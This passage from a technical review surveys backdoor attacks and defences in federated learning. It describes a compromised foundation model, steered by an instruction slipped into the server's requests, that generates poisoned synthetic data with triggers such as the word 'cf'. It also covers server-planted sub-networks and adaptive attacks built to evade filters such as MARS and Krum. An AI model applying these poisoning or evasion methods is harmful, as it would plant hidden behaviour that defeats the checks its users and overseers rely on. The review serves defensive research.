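Clients could also upload embeddings, the lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes from images. A person cannot inspect these by eye, but using them restricts the attacker's choice of trigger. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) describes the same restriction in a related system, where clients train only a small linear classifier on top of a fixed network. The trigger must shift an image's embedding in a direction that the linear classifier can associate with the target class. If a white patch in the corner does not change the embedding, relabelling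 images cannot make that patch work. An attacker who has the same network can test triggers before uploading anything.

### A tainted foundation model and honest clients

A server without suitable public data may ask a foundation model to create some. Foundation models are large models trained on broad collections of data, such as GPT-4 for text and DALL·E for images. Li, Wu and Wang had already shown that a compromised language model could backdoor a federated system through a public dataset. In *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2024), they tested such an attack on images and news articles and tried seven defences against it. No client is malicious, and the attacker acts only once:

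1. The attacker slips an instruction into the server's requests to the foundation model. It describes the trigger and the target class and gives a few clean and poisoned examples.
2. The foundation model produces 10,000 synthetic examples. In every class except the target, 20% of them carry the trigger and the wrong label.
3. The server trains a starting model on this data and sends it to the clients.
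4. Each client trains the model on its own clean data and sends it back.
5. The server averages the clients' models, then improves the average by distilling their combined predictions on the same synthetic data.

The last two steps repeated for 50 rounds. *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the attack and gives examples of poisoned data. Instructions teach the language model to treat a positive film review as negative if it ends with the meaningless word "cf". For images, the model writes prompts for an image generator, and a generated picture of a dog playing with a tennis ball is labelled "cat".

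In the later study, the attack succeeded 82% to 96% of the time on images and 71% to 79% on news articles. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. A conventional attack by a malicious client that enlarged its update by 300% succeeded less than 10% of the time when the server chose a fraction of the clients in each round, and 20% to 64% of the time when every client took part in every round.

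When every client receives the backdoor from the server, defences that look for unusual client updates can't single it out. Suppose one weight carries the backdoor and starts at 0.90. After training on clean data, ten honest clients return values between 0.88 and 0.91. The average, the median and the upload that Krum would select are all close to 0.90, so the backdoor remains in the shared model. Li and colleagues found that attack success rates on images were still 79% to 96% with Krum.

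### How much of this attack would survive a single round

The 50 rounds helped this backdoor because each distillation step renewed it. Li and colleagues tested the two uses of the synthetic data separately on CIFAR-10. When they poisoned only the data for the starting model, the attack worked at first, but its success rate gradually fell to 10%. When they poisoned only the data for distillation, the success rate took 40 rounds to reach 80%.

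In the earlier study's text experiments, by contrast, the attack still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time after up to 50 rounds of clean training, even though the server used poisoned data only for the starting model. How quickly clean data removes a backdoor therefore seems to depend on the task and the model. A one-shot client trains only once, but usually for longer than in an ordinary round.

If a one-shot server sends out no starting model, its clients' models are never trained on the poisoned data. They would probably classify a picture of a dog with the trigger as a dog. A student that learns only from their predictions would then learn to ignore the trigger, just as a clean teacher protected the student from simple white-square triggers in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. The server loses this protection if it trains on the labels that come with the generated data, so methods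 such as FedDEO, which train a classifier directly on images from a diffusion model, are more exposed.

The server can also inspect the synthetic data before using it. In Li and colleagues' tests, the attack's success rate rose above 80% once the poisoned share exceeded 10%. In a balanced set of 10,000 images with ten classes, that share amounts to over 900 images with the same trigger and wrong label. A search for repeated patterns might find them, though a natural-looking trigger such as a tennis ball would be harder to notice than a corner patch.

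### Limiting the activations that carry the backdoor

Bi and Li (2024), in *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration*, proposed a defence that examines the shared model instead of the clients' updates. It relies on an observation from earlier research, that a trigger often causes unusually large signals inside a backdoored network. The server therefore puts an upper limit $z_l$ on the signals $v$ in selected layers:

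$$\tau_l(v) = \min(v,\, z_l)$$

Suppose a neuron's signal reaches at most 3 on ordinary images and 20 on images with the trigger. Capping the signal at 3.5 leaves ordinary images unaffected but cuts the trigger's signal to less than a fifth of its original strength.

The server has no clean data from which to choose the limits, so it uses the synthetic data, even though that data may contain the trigger. It minimises

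$$\sum_{x}\sum_{c}\big[\bar g_c(x;z) - g_c(x)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_{l}\|z_l\|_2$$

Here $g_c(x)$ is the original model's logit for class $c$, and $\bar g_c(x;z)$ is the logit with the limits in place. The first term keeps the model's behaviour roughly the same, and the second lowers the limits. The formula doesn't use the labels, because the attacker may have changed them. After each update, the server checks how much the limits reduce accuracy on the synthetic data. If the drop is below a threshold, it multiplies $\lambda$ by 1.1 to tighten the limits. Otherwise it divides $\lambda$ by 1.1. The model's weights don't change.

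The table gives the range of results over 16 image experiments with the tainted foundation model.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Largest loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% to 96.4% | – |
| Krum | 79.2% to 96.4% | 44.4 points |
| Limiting the size of updates | 45.5% to 95.6% | 12.9 points |
| Differential privacy | 43.7% to 96.3% | 18.5 points |
| Pruning inactive neurons | 62.2% to 87.2% | 2.9 points |
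| Limiting activations | 2.5% to 23.1% | 4.7 points |

The new defence was less effective against backdoors planted by clients. With two malicious clients out of ten on CIFAR-10, it reduced attack success rates from between 60% and 96% to between 22% and 41%, but clean accuracy fell by up to 6.8 points. Without an attack, clean accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points.

The first term creates a weakness because it also trains the model to keep its original answers on any triggered images in the synthetic data. The defence works only if the backdoor's large signals raise the second term more than they lower the first. An attacker who knew about the limits could try to build a backdoor from signals of ordinary size, which Bi and Li did not test. A one-shot server could apply the method to its finished student, since the method needs only a model and synthetic data. But the server in the experiments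 adjusted the limits over 50 rounds, and a one-shot server would have to do all of that tuning at once.

### When the server plants the backdoor

Server-side defences cannot help if the server is the attacker. It can skip them, or run them properly and then alter the model before sending it out.

In DABS, the attack by Sun and colleagues, the server hides a sub-network $s$ in the shared model. The sub-network is only one neuron wide in each layer, and the server trains it on public images $x$:

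$$\min_{s}\; \sum_{x}\Big[s(x)^2 + \lambda\,\big(s(T(x)) - a\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term trains the sub-network to output zero for an ordinary image, and the second trains it to output a large number $a$ when the image contains the trigger. The server then overwrites randomly chosen neurons in the shared model with this narrow sub-network. On ordinary images, the sub-network outputs almost zero and the remaining neurons classify the image as usual. When the trigger appears, the sub-network's large output pushes the model towards the target class.

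Sun and colleagues repeated the replacement every ten rounds and also tried a single replacement at the end of training, which is closer to what a one-shot server would do. The table compares the two on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | Clients' data | Success, one replacement | Accuracy loss, one replacement | Success, repeated | Accuracy loss, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | Similar | 96.8% | 3.3 points | 100% | 0.4 points |
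| White patch | Label-skewed | 100% | 0.3 points | 100% | 0.2 points |
| Logo | Similar | 99.6% | 7.9 points | 99.8% | 0.3 points |
| Logo | Label-skewed | 99.8% | 0.5 points | 99.9% | 0.2 points |

DABS worked with both single and repeated replacements, but a single replacement sometimes reduced accuracy much more. Client training between repeated replacements may have restored some of the lost accuracy. A one-shot server has no later client training, but it could repair the model with its own distillation data. It could also skip DABS and train the student on triggered images with the target label.

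### What clients can check

Sun and colleagues did not test any defences against DABS, so their experiments don't show how well clients could protect themselves. But the way the attack works suggests where different checks would succeed or fail.

The easiest check for a client is to test the finished model on its own data. This would expose a crude attack that lowered accuracy by 8 points, if the client knew what accuracy to expect. It would not expose a loss of 0.3 points, because on 500 test images the measured accuracy of an 85% accurate model would vary by about 1.6 points from chance alone. Clients could instead search for a hidden trigger, using clean, labelled data that many servers lack. But Neural Cleanse's failures on distilled datasets show that such a search can miss a backdoor. Clients should also compare cryptographic fingerprints of the models they receive, in case the server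 sends a backdoored version to only some of them.

Trusted hardware would let clients check the procedure as well as the result. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot alter. The processor signs a statement identifying the program, and each client verifies it before uploading its model. If the same program signs the finished model, the server cannot insert a sub-network afterwards without invalidating the signature. The clients must also approve the public datasets and pretrained models that the program loads, because an unaltered program would still pass on a backdoor from a tainted foundation model. The protection fails if the server's operator extracts the processor's signing key.

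Verifiable computation lets clients rely on mathematics instead of a hardware maker. For plain averaging, each client can publish a commitment, a value that hides its weights but prevents the client from changing them later. With a suitable scheme, anyone can combine the commitments and check that they match the total the server announced. A server that added a DABS sub-network to the average would fail this check.

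Distillation is much harder to verify because it consists of many thousands of non-linear steps, each dependent on earlier ones. In DENSE, the generator alone goes through 6,000 updates, each involving every client's model. The server would need to prove that it carried out every step correctly, using random numbers it could not manipulate. An independent party could instead repeat the training from the same uploads and random numbers, but that party would also see every client's model.

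Research on verifiable federated learning also covers dishonest clients. In one set of tests in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), 10% to 40% of the clients were malicious, and the detector found nearly all of them under most of the six attacks. Those detection rates don't show whether clients could catch a server that had tampered with a distilled model.

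## Filtering client models and purifying the final one

An honest server can also try to stop a backdoor before training, by filtering out client models it doesn't trust, or afterwards, by purifying the finished model, which means retraining it until any backdoor fades. Researchers tested the main methods over many rounds of ordinary federated learning, so whether each can be used after a single upload depends on the information it needs.

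### Robust Knowledge Distillation

Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, combined filtering with distillation. In each round of their method, RKD, the server does the following:

1. It measures how closely the direction of each client's weights $\theta_i$ matches that of the current shared model:

$$s_i = \frac{\theta_i \cdot \theta_{\text{global}}}{\|\theta_i\|\,\|\theta_{\text{global}}\|}$$

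2. It groups clients with similar scores, using an algorithm called HDBSCAN that finds dense groups and leaves out isolated points. It trusts the group with the highest average score.
3. It takes the median of each weight within that group and keeps only the models close to this median.
4. It averages the weights of the remaining models, then trains the averaged model to copy their combined predictions on unlabelled images.

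The third step checks each client's distance from the median, which can catch models that the first step misses. If the shared model's weights are 3 and 4, a client that uploads 4 and 3 scores 0.96 in the first step, while a client that uploads 30 and 40 gets a perfect score of 1, although its weights are ten times too large.

The tests used 30 clients, of which 20%, 40% or 60% were malicious, and each malicious client poisoned half its data. The datasets were CIFAR-10, handwritten characters and pictures of clothing. The five attacks included A3FL's optimised triggers and a backdoor designed to survive distillation. Alharbi and colleagues report accuracy above 80% and attack success rates below 17%. They show results for individual attacks only as graphs, without exact figures before and after the defence.

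Both filtering steps contributed to the defense. Without them, distillation worked reasonably well when 20% of clients used a split trigger, but much less well at 40%. Filtering without distillation kept attack success low, but accuracy was about 20% lower than with the full method.

The results also depended on HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size. When it was fixed at two clients, malicious models passed the filter. With 30 clients, RKD instead starts the minimum at six and lowers it by one each round. It reaches two by the fifth round, so the reported benefit must come from the first four rounds.

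A one-shot server has no current shared model to use in the first step. RKD's first round compares uploads with the untrained starting model, and a one-shot server could do the same if it had sent that model to clients. But the score would measure how much training had changed the direction of the weights, which also depends on how long a client trained and on what data, so an honest client could score lower than an attacker. If clients chose their own starting weights, the score would be almost meaningless.

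### MARS: scoring neurons by their sensitivity

*MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) argues that filters fail because they look for unusual uploads, and attackers can make a backdoored upload look ordinary. It instead uses a property more closely tied to the backdoor, called a neuron's backdoor energy, which is how much the neuron's output changes when the trigger appears.

The server can't measure it directly without the trigger and clean images, but it can calculate an upper limit. For neuron $k$ in layer $l$,

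$$\mathrm{BE}_k^{(l)} \;\le\; \big\|f_k^{(l)}\big\|_{\text{Lip}}\;\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\big\|f^{(i)}\big\|_{\text{Lip}}\;\,\mathbb{E}_x\big\|x-T(x)\big\|$$

Here $T(x)$ is the image with the trigger, $f^{(i)}$ is layer $i$ and $f_k^{(l)}$ is the neuron. The Lipschitz constant $\|\cdot\|_{\text{Lip}}$ is the largest factor by which a function can enlarge a change in its input. For a simple neuron with weights 3 and 4, it is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. Only the first factor differs between neurons in the same layer, so MARS uses that factor alone as the energy. The server can compute it from the uploaded weights.

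MARS keeps the highest 5% of energies in each layer and joins them into one list per client. It then splits the clients into two groups by how similar their lists are. Different backdoored models may have their most sensitive neurons in different places, so MARS compares the values regardless of order, using the Wasserstein distance. For lists of equal length, this is the average difference after sorting. Wan and colleagues give an example with two backdoored models, whose energies are (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (5, 5, 3, 2, 2), and an honest one with (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The backdoored models are 0.4 apart, while the honest one is 2.0 and 2.4 away from them. Straight-line distance would put the first backdoored model closer to the honest one than to the other backdoored one.

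The server accepts only the group with lower energies, even if it is smaller. If the two groups are less than 0.03 apart, it accepts both.

The main tests had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, with mild label skew ($\alpha = 0.9$). Each round included 20 clients, always with exactly four attackers. Besides model replacement, Wan and colleagues tried CerP, which keeps malicious updates close to honest ones, and 3DFed, which checks whether the server accepted earlier uploads and adapts. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

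| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, MARS | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | 99.7% | 9.4% | 78.3% | 85.2% |
| CerP | 93.7% | 10.0% | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| 3DFed | 96.8% | 9.9% | 84.4% | 85.1% |

The remaining attack success rates were close to 10% on datasets with ten classes and about 1% on CIFAR-100. They probably include test images that already belonged to the target class. If so, the backdoors had almost disappeared. MARS also found every attacker when 95% of clients were malicious.

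MARS needs no earlier rounds, so a one-shot server could run it before training with DENSE if all clients used the same architecture. The 0.03 threshold would probably need to change, because honest models could differ by more than that after longer, separate training. The server would then discard the group with higher energies even if nobody had attacked, and this group might contain the clients that had trained longest.

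### What "one-shot" means in One-Shot Backdoor Removal

In their survey of one-shot federated learning, Amato and colleagues list *One-Shot Backdoor Removal for Federated Learning* (Pan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) under adversarial robustness, but describe it as "one-time backdoor removal". The paper may therefore not solve the problem of filtering a single set of uploads, although it appears to at first.

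According to its abstract, *One-Shot Backdoor Removal for Federated Learning* proposes a method that finds and neutralises backdoors "in a single update cycle", as an alternative to repeated, resource-intensive detection. "One-shot" therefore describes the removal, and the abstract does not mention clients that upload only once.

The method could still suit a one-shot server, because it combines anomaly detection with a new way of aggregating updates and needs little access to data. But even if it succeeds in ordinary rounds, its anomaly detection may not work on separately trained models.

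### MULTIKD: every client model as a teacher

Filters can miss an attacker, so some researchers try to clean the shared model instead. *MULTIKD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for federated learning on graphs, such as molecules, where atoms are nodes and bonds are links. A trigger in a graph is a small pattern of nodes and links.

In each round, the server averages the client models and uses the result as the student. All the client models become teachers, including any backdoored ones. The student trains on a small set of clean, labelled graphs with the loss

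$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the correct labels. The second compares attention maps, which show how strongly each layer responds to each node. The third compares how similar these maps are from one layer to the next. The loss doesn't use the teachers' final predictions, so a malicious client can't influence the student just by predicting the wrong class.

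The server had ten clients and used five in each round. Zhang and colleagues do not state how many were malicious. The table shows the results for UGBA, an attack with triggers that adapt to each graph.

| Dataset | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 73.9% | 0.1% | 62.3% | 72.1% |
| NCI1 (chemical compounds) | 89.1% | 3.1% | 64.2% | 69.0% |
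| DD (proteins) | 98.9% | 8.0% | 69.2% | 75.7% |
| AIDS (molecules) | 89.5% | 3.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

After purification, none of the four attacks succeeded more than 8.6% of the time on any of the four datasets. With label-skewed clients, the highest success rate was 9.7%, but accuracy fell by up to 6.3 percentage points.

Some of these figures should be read with caution. The server's clean data was 5% of the test set, which could have raised the measured accuracy if the final test included the same graphs. Another attack on NCI1 succeeded only 0.1% of the time after purification. NCI1 has two classes, and the model misclassified 31% of ordinary graphs, so it should have put more triggered graphs in the target class by mistake. The purified model may have been biased towards the other class.

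The experiments also don't show how much the teachers helped. Removing either the attention loss or the layer-comparison loss raised the attack success rate to between 14% and 43%. Zhang and colleagues write that training on the correct labels alone would not be enough, but their ablation table doesn't include that test.

### CLIP-Fed: a reference from outside the federation

In *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Gai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, a model that no client had trained, as the teacher. CLIP was trained on images and captions, and it represents both as lists of numbers that can be compared. A picture of a frog and the word "frog" should receive similar lists.

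The CLIP-Fed method needs images but no client data. A multimodal language model creates the images from descriptions such as "a small airplane beneath a cloudy sky". The server then splits an image into coarse and fine patterns, measures which of these a visible trigger changes most, and adds noise to those to imitate unknown triggers.

In each round, the server first groups the client models and keeps a group containing at least half of the clients. It averages those models and purifies the average in two ways. One moves the model's internal features for each image towards CLIP's features for the correct class and away from those of other classes. If a trigger has pulled pictures of dogs towards "cat", this should pull them back. The other distils CLIP's predictions into the shared model:

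$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{kt}} = \ell(\text{model},\,y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{CLIP}\,\|\,\text{model})$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy with the correct label $y$, and $\beta$ sets CLIP's influence. The tests had 100 clients with label-skewed data. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Attack | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
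| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 96.1% | 2.8% | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| Split trigger (DBA) | 91.7% | 1.9% | 78.2% | 81.8% |
| Attack on critical layers | 14.2% | 0.2% | 79.3% | 76.7% |
| Sign changes in critical layers | 18.1% | 1.4% | 77.4% | 80.9% |

Gai and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients from 20% to 40% on a version of CIFAR-10 with some rare classes. The fixed-patch attack succeeded between 89.7% and 97.6% of the time without a defence and less than 5% of the time with CLIP-Fed. With FEDCPA, an older defence that compares clients' most important weights, the attack succeeded 5.5% of the time when 20% of clients were malicious but 90% of the time when 30% were.

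The purification seems to help, but the tests don't show how well it works alone. With the filter on, removing the feature correction raised the fixed patch's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 2.6% to 6.3%, and removing the distillation raised it to 7.4%. None of the tests used CLIP without the filter.

A one-shot server could apply both purification steps to its finished student model, whatever architecture the clients used. However, CLIP was probably trained on many photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, and it would be less reliable on hospital scans. The image generator and CLIP are also outside components, which can carry their own backdoors.

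### Purifying with teachers that may be poisoned

MULTIKD uses client models to clean a model that those same clients may have poisoned. Zhang and colleagues argue that backdoored models behave normally on clean inputs, so their responses to clean graphs still contain useful knowledge. Hong, Zeng and colleagues' experiments support this for image models, since none of their ten backdoors passed to a student trained on clean images. The argument fails if the attacker chose a pattern that already occurs in clean images, as Lee and colleagues did.

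It also fails when the server has no clean inputs. In DENSE, the client models guide the generator, so a poisoned model may influence both the synthetic images and the predictions on them. Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD and the self-distillation method of Li and colleagues both try to prevent this by shuffling the teacher's channels.

MULTIKD and RKD both initialize the student with an average of client models, which may already contain the backdoor. Suppose this average and the teachers all give a clean picture of a dog a 90% probability of being a dog. The loss for copying the teachers is then zero, even if the average classifies a dog with the trigger as a cat. Clean data does not correct this error, so the backdoor fades only if other changes to the weights happen to disturb it.

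This may explain why clean distillation worked for Hong and colleagues but failed in RKD when the server faced many attackers without its filters. Hong and colleagues' students did not start with the teacher's weights, while RKD's student began as an average of client models. The attacks and numbers of teachers also differed, so the starting weights are probably only part of the reason.

A one-shot server can avoid this problem by training a new student from random weights, which contain no backdoor to remove. The student can still learn a backdoor from poisoned answers, but if the server has clean images, even unlabelled ones, training a new student should be safer than averaging the uploaded models and trying to clean the result.

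The server may also discover an attacker later. For ordinary federated learning, the method in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the attacker's past updates from the shared model and uses distillation to restore its performance. A distilled one-shot student has no such updates to subtract, but if the server has kept the uploads, it can train a new student without the attacker's model and without requesting anything more from the clients.

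### Attackers who know the defence

Wan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about MARS and trained their models to have low backdoor energy. Mild pressure made no difference. Stronger pressure lowered the malicious models' energy below that of honest ones, so the server accepted the malicious models and rejected nearly all the others. The attack success rate was 100%, and accuracy fell to 10%.

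Their remedy, MARS*, treats the larger group as trustworthy instead of the one with lower energy. It reduced attack success to 9.3% and restored accuracy to 85%. But MARS* needs an honest majority, so it loses the protection MARS offered when 95% of clients were malicious. The server has to choose between the two methods without knowing which attack to expect.

Fenaux and colleagues designed a more precise attack on MARS but did not run it. It trains the malicious model to match the honest models' whole distribution of energies, so neither version of MARS would have two distinct groups to separate. A one-shot attacker can't see the honest models, but it could train several clean models on its own data and imitate those.

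*Hammer and Anvil* analyses defences by how far a malicious update lies from the average honest one. Filters and robust averaging stop large deviations. Purification removes small ones, because a weakly planted backdoor disappears before the model loses much accuracy. The two defences work together only if their ranges overlap. For example, if a filter rejects deviations above 6 and purification removes backdoors with deviations below 4, an attacker who knows both limits can choose 5.

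To close this gap, Fenaux and colleagues fine-tuned the shared model on 2,000 clean, labelled images after filtering. They began with a high learning rate and limited the size of each step so that training didn't destroy the weights. Used alone, this purification failed against one malicious client out of 20, with an attack success rate of 87%. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with other defences. The attacker knew the defence and saw all the honest clients' updates first.

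| First defence | Malicious clients needed to defeat it alone | Malicious clients needed with fine-tuning added | Attack success with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% |
| Limit on update size | 1 | 4 | 67.9% |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 2 | 84.7% |

For the first three rows, the last column gives the result with eight malicious clients. Fenaux and colleagues call these combinations undefeated, apparently because they count an attack as successful only above 50%. A backdoor that works on more than a third of images could still be useful to an attacker. The protection also reduced accuracy in some cases. With eight malicious clients, accuracy was 80.1% with FLAME alone and 74.9% with the combination.

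By this theory, MARS and MULTIKD are both incomplete, because MARS only filters client models and MULTIKD only purifies the final one. CLIP-Fed does both, though nobody has tested it against this attacker. Honest models differ more in one-shot learning, so the filter must allow larger deviations, and purification then has to remove stronger backdoors. But the attacker would have to guess how much deviation the filter allows, and 3DFed loses its main advantage because the attacker can't find out whether the server accepted its model.

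### The same defence, very different results

FLAME, which groups updates by direction, limits their size and adds noise, performs very differently under different test conditions. In the CLIP-Fed experiments, a fixed patch on CIFAR-10 succeeded 3.6% of the time against FLAME. In *BackFed*, the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, a fixed patch on the same dataset succeeded 84% of the time with FLAME and 58% without any defence. Only 4% of the updates FLAME flagged were malicious, so it was mostly removing honest clients.

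The two studies split the data differently. Dao and colleagues selected clients at random, so the number of attackers varied from round to round, and they started the attack after the shared model had converged. Their results suggest that the low success rates reported for RKD, MARS, MULTIKD and CLIP-Fed might not hold under other conditions, although the benchmark did not include any of these four.

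Mistakes in published code can also distort comparisons. Dao and colleagues found that A3FL's code allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and the attack became much weaker once they fixed this. The code for 3DFed had an error that impaired DeepSight, a rival defence. RKD's tests included A3FL, and MARS's included both 3DFed and DeepSight. If those tests reused the faulty code, they may have overstated the strength of A3FL or the weakness of DeepSight.

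The benchmark's single-round test, in which all the attackers submitted enlarged models together, is closer to one-shot learning, where each client uploads once. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded 76% of the time against Krum, compared with 5% for the same trigger when attackers acted over many rounds without enlarging their models. Krum selects an upload with close neighbours, and the enlarged models were close to one another, though far from the honest ones. Malicious clients in one-shot learning could exploit this by uploading nearly identical models, especially if label skew scatters the honest ones.

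Defences that keep attack success low can also reduce accuracy or flag honest updates. A defence called RLR, which reverses changes to weights when too few clients agree on their direction, stopped most attacks on handwritten characters. But when the researchers used it from the start of training, without an attack, accuracy was 28%, compared with 75% for plain averaging. BackdoorIndicator, which uses unusual images to test uploads, wrongly flagged 99% of honest updates in rounds without attackers.

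### What could run after a single upload

Researchers disagree about whether the server may hold clean data. Dao and colleagues exclude it from their benchmark because they think it conflicts with the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. Fenaux and colleagues consider a small set realistic if it comes from public sources or from users who agree to share it. They limit the set to less data than one client holds, since a server with much more could train a good model without the clients.

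DENSE accepts client models with different architectures, but a filter that compares weights or neurons layer by layer requires them to share one. The table lists CLIP-Fed's filter and purification separately because their requirements differ. The last column describes what each method's design would allow, because the experiments used repeated rounds or, for Pan and colleagues, do not establish that training used a single upload.

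| Method | Several rounds? | Clean data? | Identical architectures? | Honest majority? | Could it run after a single upload? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RKD | Yes, for its reference model | Unlabelled images | Yes | Only within the trusted group | Only with a shared starting model as the reference |
| MARS | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, with a new threshold |
| MARS* | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a new threshold |
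| Pan and colleagues | No, one update cycle | Little or none | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly |
| MULTIKD | No | Small labelled set | Yes | Unclear | Yes, but its student starts as an average of the uploads |
| CLIP-Fed, filter | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but label skew would weaken it |
| CLIP-Fed, purification | No | Generated images and a clean CLIP | No | No | Yes, on the finished student |
| Unlearning past updates | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No, but the server must know the attacker | No, but the server could retrain without that client |
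| FLAME, Krum or Multi-Metrics with fine-tuning | No | About 2,000 labelled images | Yes, for the filter | Yes | Yes, but label skew would weaken the filter |
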